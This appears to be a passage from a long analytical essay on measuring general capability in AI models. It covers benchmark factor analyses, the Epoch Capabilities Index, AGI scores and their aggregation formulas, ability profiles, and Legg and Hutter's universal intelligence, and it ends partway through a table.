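The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor. According to Krakauer, this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, but *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives 85%. Zhu reports that the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.73, which implies that the first principal component accounts for at least 75% of the variance. The 66% presumably comes from a model that also included separate factors for broad abilities.

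By Krakauer's account, Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence in the models. They thought the scores were closer to crystallized intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skill. They proposed the term "artificial general achievement" and did not conclude that the models were intelligent.

Later analyses also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

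Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, so they estimated the rest. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first component, and no group of benchmarks dominated it. The second component had little to do with overall strength. It had coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that this component may reflect how much training a model has had on each kind of task. The scores overlap so much that five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a typical error of about four percentage points.

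Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models' scores, not the gaps between them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explains only about half of the variance. The analysis excluded benchmarks from before 2023 and estimated missing scores, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others. A second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component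 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The first component can be large even when the tasks cover a narrow range. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Ten programs that could only do cybersecurity might produce the same figure.

Weaknesses that all models share don't show up either. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology, each in a text version and a picture version. The models generally did worse with pictures, but people did not. If the same weakness lowered the models' benchmark scores, rescaling each column to an average of 0 would hide it, just as it hid Ann, Ben and Cara's poor performance on test A.

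### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores agree so closely, Epoch AI combines them into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates these values together, choosing the ones that best fit the observed scores. Difficulty is therefore extrinsic, since it depends on how other models did. The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, such as a recent model and a much older one, because the scores of other models tested on both sets show which benchmarks are harder.

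The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. Suppose four benchmarks have the same difficulty and steepness. One model scores 88% in mathematics and 20% on each of the other three, while another scores 37% on all four. Because the four curves are identical, any value of C predicts the same score on every benchmark. The best prediction for each model is its average score, 37%, so both get the same index.

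The two models could also raise their index scores by the same amount if the even model added three percentage points on every benchmark and the specialist added twelve in mathematics alone. The index therefore mixes capability and generality. A very high score requires strong results on hard benchmarks in most areas, but either model in the example could have a middling one.

Epoch AI's warning applies only if someone has tested the specialist outside its domain. A model needs only four benchmark scores to get an index value. If all four were in mathematics, a mathematical specialist could get a high value, because missing scores don't lower it.

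Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for some domains, which make it easier to spot models with uneven abilities. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Both indexes measure models relative to other models, so a model with equal indexes in every domain could still be much worse than a person in some of them.

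Zhu tested how much information a single number loses by predicting models' scores on each of four benchmarks based on paid work or tool use from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain. However, it depended on the prediction method. The average did better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, but probably not all of them.

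### Release date and model size

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose ten older models average 20% on both a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, and ten newer models average 80% on both. Suppose also that within each group, the standard deviation on each benchmark is 10 points and the two scores are unrelated. The correlation across all twenty models is then 0.9, although mathematics scores do not help predict coding scores among models of the same age.

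Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as a real example. They cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this change precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

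Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed 19 kinds of task and found a factor that explained 72% of the common variance. The number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) accounted for nearly half of the variation in models' scores on this factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

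Kearns considers the factor largely a stand-in for size and proposes a statistical model that takes size into account. That model replaces the dominant factor with three smaller ones, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But a version that ignored size and only stretched the scale near 0% and 100% gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the stretching, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the factor.

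None of this rules out a general ability. Larger and newer models might do better on every benchmark because they have more of it. Adjusting for size or date would then remove some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer studied how the first component, which he calls G, changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

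Most of the analysis uses five benchmarks for which enough models had complete scores: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on the first four benchmarks.

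| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the leading companies took the same approach in the second period, training ever larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later the companies began to specialize. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, and others concentrated on code or tool use. In the last period, a second component appeared to separate models good at long reasoning from those good at recall.

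The last period has too few models to support this account. Krakauer notes that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks, and calls the second component only suggestive. When he shuffled the scores of the third period's seven models, the first component reached 64%, its share in the last period, about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often. The result for the last period is therefore compatible with no general factor or with one as strong as before.

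The earlier drop is based on more data. With all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Each period lasted about a year or less, so Krakauer reasonably argues that steady progress over time can't explain much of the difference. He concludes that the models had really diverged. But each period included only seven models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.96, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

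When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, without dropping the older ones, the first component for the four benchmarks stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The large gap between the oldest and newest models keeps this figure high and could hide a change among recent models.

To remove that gap, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below it. For the 19 models with all five scores, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were positive. A model that is unusually good at one benchmark for its release date therefore tends to be unusually good at the others. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because it uses the most complete data and doesn't depend on how the years are divided into periods.

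Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as evidence that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is close to the value Krakauer found.

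The individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with programming. The benchmarks in each pair may test related skills, but the correlations are not evidence that models sacrifice one skill for another.

### A weaker factor and less general models

Even if the fall from 92% to 64% is real, it doesn't follow that any model has become narrower, although Krakauer concludes that the field is moving toward greater diversity rather than toward AGI. Suppose three early models and three later ones take the same benchmarks.

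| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Early model 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Early model 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Later model 1 | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Later model 2 | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Later model 3 | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The first component explains all of the variance among the early models but only half among the later ones, even though every later model beats every early model in every subject. If being able to do a subject means scoring at least 80%, breadth has risen from zero subjects to three. The later models' scores are slightly less even across subjects, with a gap of ten points where the early models had none, but the component's share of the variance would fall just as far if the gap were one point.

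The change in the component shows that the later models have different strengths, so users have more reason to choose between them by subject. A benchmark average can't show whether a model also fails easy questions within a subject. METR's slopes are better evidence of that, and they have changed little.

Saturated benchmarks, where most models score near the maximum, can also weaken the factor. When the real differences between models are small, random variation makes up more of the differences in their scores. Suppose models' true scores on any two of four benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and independent random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points is added to each score. If the true scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores correlate at about 0.83, and the first principal component explains about 87% of the variance in standardized scores.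 If the standard deviation of the true scores falls to 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.45 and the share explained to about 59%.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Observed correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.87 | 90% |
| 3 points | 0.45 | 59% |

The relationship between the models' true scores is the same in both rows. Random variation of 3 points is plausible, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can shift by one to three points between identical runs. Different testing software can shift them by more than five points. Krakauer took scores from many companies' own reports, so his data probably contain both kinds of variation.

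Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models score above 90%, says that saturation makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis, and estimates that MMLU scores will level off at 94%. Saturation is most likely to affect the last period, when the models were strongest.

The factor seems to persist on newer and harder benchmarks. In Zhu's scores from July 2026, which include difficult tests of science and professional work, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. That analysis combines models of different ages, so it can't rule out that the factor has weakened somewhat among models released at the same time.

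### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model performs on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers improve all of them anyway because customers want models that can do many things.

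Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they reflected one general ability or broad investment in separate abilities. A company with a large budget can pay to improve its model's mathematics, coding and writing, so the model will lead on most benchmarks even if these abilities have nothing in common. The general factor would then measure something like total investment. As in Thomson's theory of bonds, a general factor can appear even when no single ability produces it.

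AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of largely unselected web text and then outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks. Their developers hadn't worked on each of those improvements separately, which is evidence that some abilities develop together.

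Claude's profile suggests the opposite, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general index would predict, and that they tended to do worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was at most one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Either extra work on mathematics or coding skills that carried over to it could narrow the gap, so a narrower gap doesn't favor either explanation.

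Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' spending. Developers invest heavily in specialized training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if any improvement raised every ability equally. But Epoch AI acknowledges that training on this material might also improve performance on many other tasks.

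The strict version of the one-ability explanation is hard to reconcile with Claude, because a developer can evidently make a model better at coding than its mathematical ability would suggest. The strict version of the other explanation is hard to reconcile with early language models. The remaining disagreement is about how much improving a model in one area also improves it in areas the developer didn't work on.

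Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its questions weren't in the models' training material, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. They should correlate if there is one underlying ability, but not if developers invest in each ability separately, because nobody would have invested in the one this benchmark measures.

The test is hard to do. Outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, which could make low correlations seem more common than they are.

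Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on completing patterns in a grid, sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning, and searching boxes for hidden tokens. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. This result favors a shared ability, but it isn't decisive, because psychologists have written about such tests for decades and the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

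The picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, was 0.87 among the six models with scores on both. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from whatever the standard benchmarks measure. But with ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

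A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in coding only, and compare both on tasks unrelated to code. This would avoid the problem of budgets, because the copies would differ only in the extra training. The experiment would have to be repeated with other skills, since coding might help with some distant tasks and not others.

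The answer affects what people can infer from a high score on the Epoch index. If one ability drives most of the scores, a model with a high index should also do well on tasks that no benchmark covers. If developers pay for each ability separately, the index is a much weaker guide to those tasks. Even then, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board, but only while developers can afford it.

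## Ability profiles and overall AGI scores

An ability profile gives an agent a separate score for each kind of ability. The general factor in benchmark scores describes a population of models, but a profile describes a single model and shows what it is bad at. Some researchers keep these scores separate, while others add them up to measure how close a model is to AGI. The total can hide weaknesses that the profile shows.

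### The AGI score

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, proposed an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% is the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
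|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reverse a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
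| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find a path through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Some writers use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, which implies 5 points for working memory instead of 4. In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models, so newer models had no official score. Anyone can grade a newer model on the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but two graders may disagree because there is no fixed test.

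GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none of them came from speed or from either kind of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven profile "jagged".

### What the average hides

A system that scored 57% in every domain would have the same total score as GPT-5. It would be mediocre at mathematics but could remember some of what a user told it yesterday, which GPT-5 could not. The total hides this difference because points in one domain make up for points missing in another.

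Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so a model that solved famous open problems in mathematics couldn't use the excess to cover a weakness elsewhere. A total of 95% guarantees at least half marks in every domain, because the system has lost only five points. But a system can score as much as 90% with a zero in one domain. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and recommends publishing the profile along with the total.

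Each domain score also combines scores for narrower abilities. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing came from speech recognition (4 out of 4) and voice quality (2 out of 3). The model got no points for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Its 7 points for reasoning include none for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback.

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that zeros in speed and memory storage shouldn't lower the overall score by the same amount, because a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability loads on g in people, and gives illustrative weights from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

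These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64% because memory storage gets only 7%, less than before. Nearly everyone can remember yesterday's conversation, so memory storage may contribute little to g, like color vision in the visual puzzles. Human loadings are therefore a poor guide to how much an ability matters when an AI lacks it completely. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and asks laboratories to report the equal-weight score too.

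Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first result may have depended on something temporary, such as material still in its context (the text it can currently process). One proposal is to retest under altered conditions and correlate the new profile with the old one. This would detect a change in the profile's shape but not in its overall level, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still show a perfect correlation.

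### A score that penalizes imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that an overall score should therefore penalize imbalance. The proposal uses power means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more influence. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. With only two domains, scoring 90% and 10%, the ordinary average would be 50%, the geometric mean 30% and the harmonic mean 18%. Two scores of 50% would give 50% under all three.

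Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

The fall from 58% to 24% shows that GPT-5's profile is uneven, but the 24% alone does not. A system that scored 24% in every domain would have a mean of 24% at every exponent, so it would get the same final score as GPT-5, which scored at least 90% in three domains. Fourati's measure therefore still combines how able a system is with how even it is, though it penalizes unevenness more than the ordinary average does.

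The price also depends heavily on how the formula handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of a full score. GPT-5's geometric mean is then

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.16

With a floor of 1% instead, the result is 39%. The data give no reason to prefer either floor, because the published domain scores come in steps of 10%, too coarse to distinguish a memory score of 1% from one of a millionth. The result also depends on the units of the floor. Fourati's main text puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 0.000001 would give a geometric mean of about 10%. The published 16% matches the scale from 0 to 1 in the appendix.

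The final score is sensitive to the same choice, and to how the framework divides memory into domains.

| GPT-5's profile | Ordinary average | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 58% | 24% |
| Memory storage at 1% instead of 0% | 58% | 36% |
| Memory storage at 30% | 61% | 55% |
| All nine other domains at 100% | 90% | 38% |
| Memory storage and retrieval combined as one domain | 62% | 55% |

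By this measure, GPT-5's score would rise more from a modest long-term memory than from perfection in everything else. Fourati, who considers the case of 30% memory, regards such large gains as a strength of the method, because fixing a bottleneck can matter more than improving what already works. The increase in the last row is harder to defend, because GPT-5's abilities would not change. Reynolds notes that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats storage and retrieval as parts of one broad ability, and scoring them as one would more than double GPT-5's score.

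As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (about 18% for its strongest version), and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its roughly 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the percentages have no common unit and a different benchmark would match the ordinary average, or neither score.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro did best with 67%. Three of the four models scored below 2% on one set of very hard contest problems. Those scores may reflect the problems' difficulty more than a missing skill, but the formula penalizes low scores equally whether the tasks are hard or easy. Spread, the measure based on difficulty, would not count failures on the hardest tasks as unevenness.

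### When strengths really do compensate

A score should penalize a weakness less if other abilities can make up for it in practice. *A Definition of AGI* describes two workarounds, which it calls "capability contortions". A model without lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and a model that makes up facts can look up the correct ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think these methods create an illusion of generality. Rereading, for instance, takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

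In Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. They accept that a test of historical knowledge then becomes a test of internet search, and propose giving human participants the same tools. A model that searches well could therefore look strong in this framework but weak in the other.

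Whether strength in one capability can compensate for weakness in another may depend on the task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that careful planning can compensate for a poor memory for future intentions, but good spatial reasoning can't compensate for not knowing how to operate a car. They asked 410 employees in six kinds of work which capabilities their most important activities require. They then combined the answers with the profiles of six AI systems using a weighted geometric mean, with separate weights for each activity.

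This makes the total more useful for choosing a system for a particular job, because the weights come from that job. But the score is only comparative. A high score doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the minimum level the job needs in every capability, and Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which systems to try out.

### ADeLe's ability levels

A domain score such as 7 out of 10 depends on which questions the tester included. ADeLe, which rates tasks on many scales of difficulty, reduces this dependence by measuring how far up each scale a model succeeds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applied ADeLe to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how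 AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and the top category is "5 or above". On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

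An AI model, GPT-4o, rated all the questions, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people had agreed on. Finding a model's ability on one scale then takes three steps:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher level than this one.
2. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
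3. Read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

About 3,800 questions testing Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science remained after the first step. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its average score to below 40% but leave its ability unchanged. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, unlike a value on the Epoch index.

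Like METR's 50% horizon, an ability level doesn't show how steeply success falls as tasks get harder, but the study also plots success against difficulty. The curve is steep for attention, so a model's ability level there is a good guide to which questions it can answer. It is much flatter for knowledge of social science.

Levels are also difficult to compare across scales. Level 4 in social reasoning and level 4 in chemistry have separate definitions and may not be equally demanding. Zhou and colleagues consider the scales comparable, but Prunty and colleagues, who wrote their own scales by the same method, explicitly decline to assume this. A model with the same level on every scale may therefore not be equally able in every respect.

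The method has particular trouble with very uneven models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a hypothetical model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. The model fails a question that needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because it lacks the natural science. But the method counts this as a failure in formal sciences, where the question's demand is highest, and the first step removes the question from the natural-science data. The model's formal-science ability then looks lower than it is, and the failure doesn't count against the natural-science ability that caused it.

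### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each of the 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on each question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor that guessed at random would score 50%.

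| Questions in the test | Predictor using ADeLe ratings | Llama model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| New tasks | 81% | 79% |
| New benchmarks | 75% | much lower |

Training the ADeLe predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model. A model's average score, the usual guide to its performance, can't help predict which questions it will answer correctly, because it implies the same chance of success on every question.

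These results support the difficulty ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor learned from each model's past answers and did not use the model's 18 ability levels. The results also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, since the predictions were almost as good with only six of the scales. Prunty and colleagues similarly reduced their own list of 18 capabilities to eight. AI raters couldn't agree about two of the original 18, and many of the others were needed to similar degrees on the same questions, which made them hard to distinguish using the data.

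### Profiles relative to people

The DeepMind framework compares an AI system with a sample of adults on ten faculties and deliberately reports the results as a profile, without an overall score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

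Under the proposed procedure, the system takes the same unpublished tests as a group of people representative of adults with at least a high-school education. Its result for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition.

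Instead of a total, they describe a few informative patterns. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does in the others. They write that a system above the median in all ten can match the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half the people across all ten. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 and scores follow a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven is below the median in all ten. A system just above the median in every faculty would match those people in everything, but most other people would still outperform it in at least one faculty.

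Percentiles can also distort the size of a weakness or strength. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 95% and 99% on a test of perception. A system would rank below almost everybody whether it scored 94% or 10%. Similarly, a system that barely beats the best people would rank at the top, as would one that far surpasses them. As AI systems improve, their profiles could therefore look flatter even if their abilities remained very uneven.

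### Gaps within a domain

Even a detailed profile averages over many tasks within each ability, and users often find that a model handles one request well but fails at another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why an average is a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular task. The model is reliable on tasks close to those it has solid knowledge of, and less reliable on tasks that fall in a wide gap between them.

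If half of a bridge's spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But someone at a random point on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on a long span, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A tester who gives every span equal weight will underestimate how often users encounter the model's weak areas.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The user is safer everywhere but still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, which are still four times as long as the others. In Gans's model, larger AI systems likewise improve without becoming relatively more even, because Gans assumes that knowledge grows by the same proportion everywhere. Developers who deliberately filled the largest gaps would get a different result.

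Predicting a model's success on individual questions is valuable even when its average score is low, because users can then rely on the model for questions it is likely to get right and avoid using it for the others.

### The case for a single number

People who compare many models or follow progress over several years need something simpler than a profile of ten or eighteen scores. Often each of two models is better at some abilities, and their profiles alone don't determine which is ahead. A single score can always be used to rank them, and it may lose little information, since one factor accounts for most of the differences between models on current benchmarks.

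However, the rankings that overall scores give most reliably are often clear without them. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so any reasonable formula puts it ahead. The formula affects only the size of the lead, which is 31 points by the ordinary average of the scores Fourati used and 17 by Fourati's measure.

When each of two models is better at some tasks, which one ranks higher also depends on the formula. On Fourati's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% to 56.5%. By the geometric mean, Claude is ahead, 42% to 40%, mainly because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens. That score matters to someone who needs a model to operate a computer, but not to someone who needs help with chemistry.

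Researchers can also track progress without an overall score. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* plots the abilities of 21 models by release date in ten separate groups, and the best scores rise in every group. The newest models had passed level 5 in every group, beyond the hardest rating in the data, so their exact levels are uncertain. The tests used only text, and the analysis included no Claude models.

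A single number like the general factor reveals little about weaknesses that all the models share. Prunty and colleagues found that AI systems differed more across cognitive dimensions than across model families. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so that domain contributed nothing to the difference between their overall scores.

Fourati concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter measure. A simpler pair would be the average and the lowest domain score. These are 57% and 0% for GPT-5, and both are 24% for the system that scores 24% in every domain.

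## Definitions of AGI and disputes over whether it exists

One AGI score covers ten domains that its designers chose. Other definitions cover many more tasks, or are based on how well a system learns instead of what it can already do. In recent disputes, people have used "AGI" to refer to level (how well a system does, or how hard its tasks are), breadth or learning, often without saying which. Separating these three meanings resolves some of the disputes, but not all.

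### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The widest definition comes from Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a game or a maze. Their formula adds up the agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

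Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which we can take to run from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favor simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The razor is advice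 about which explanation to believe, and a tester who wants to know how an agent will handle a hospital or a factory has little reason to think the simplest environments matter most.

A small example shows how the sum treats specialists. Take three environments with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
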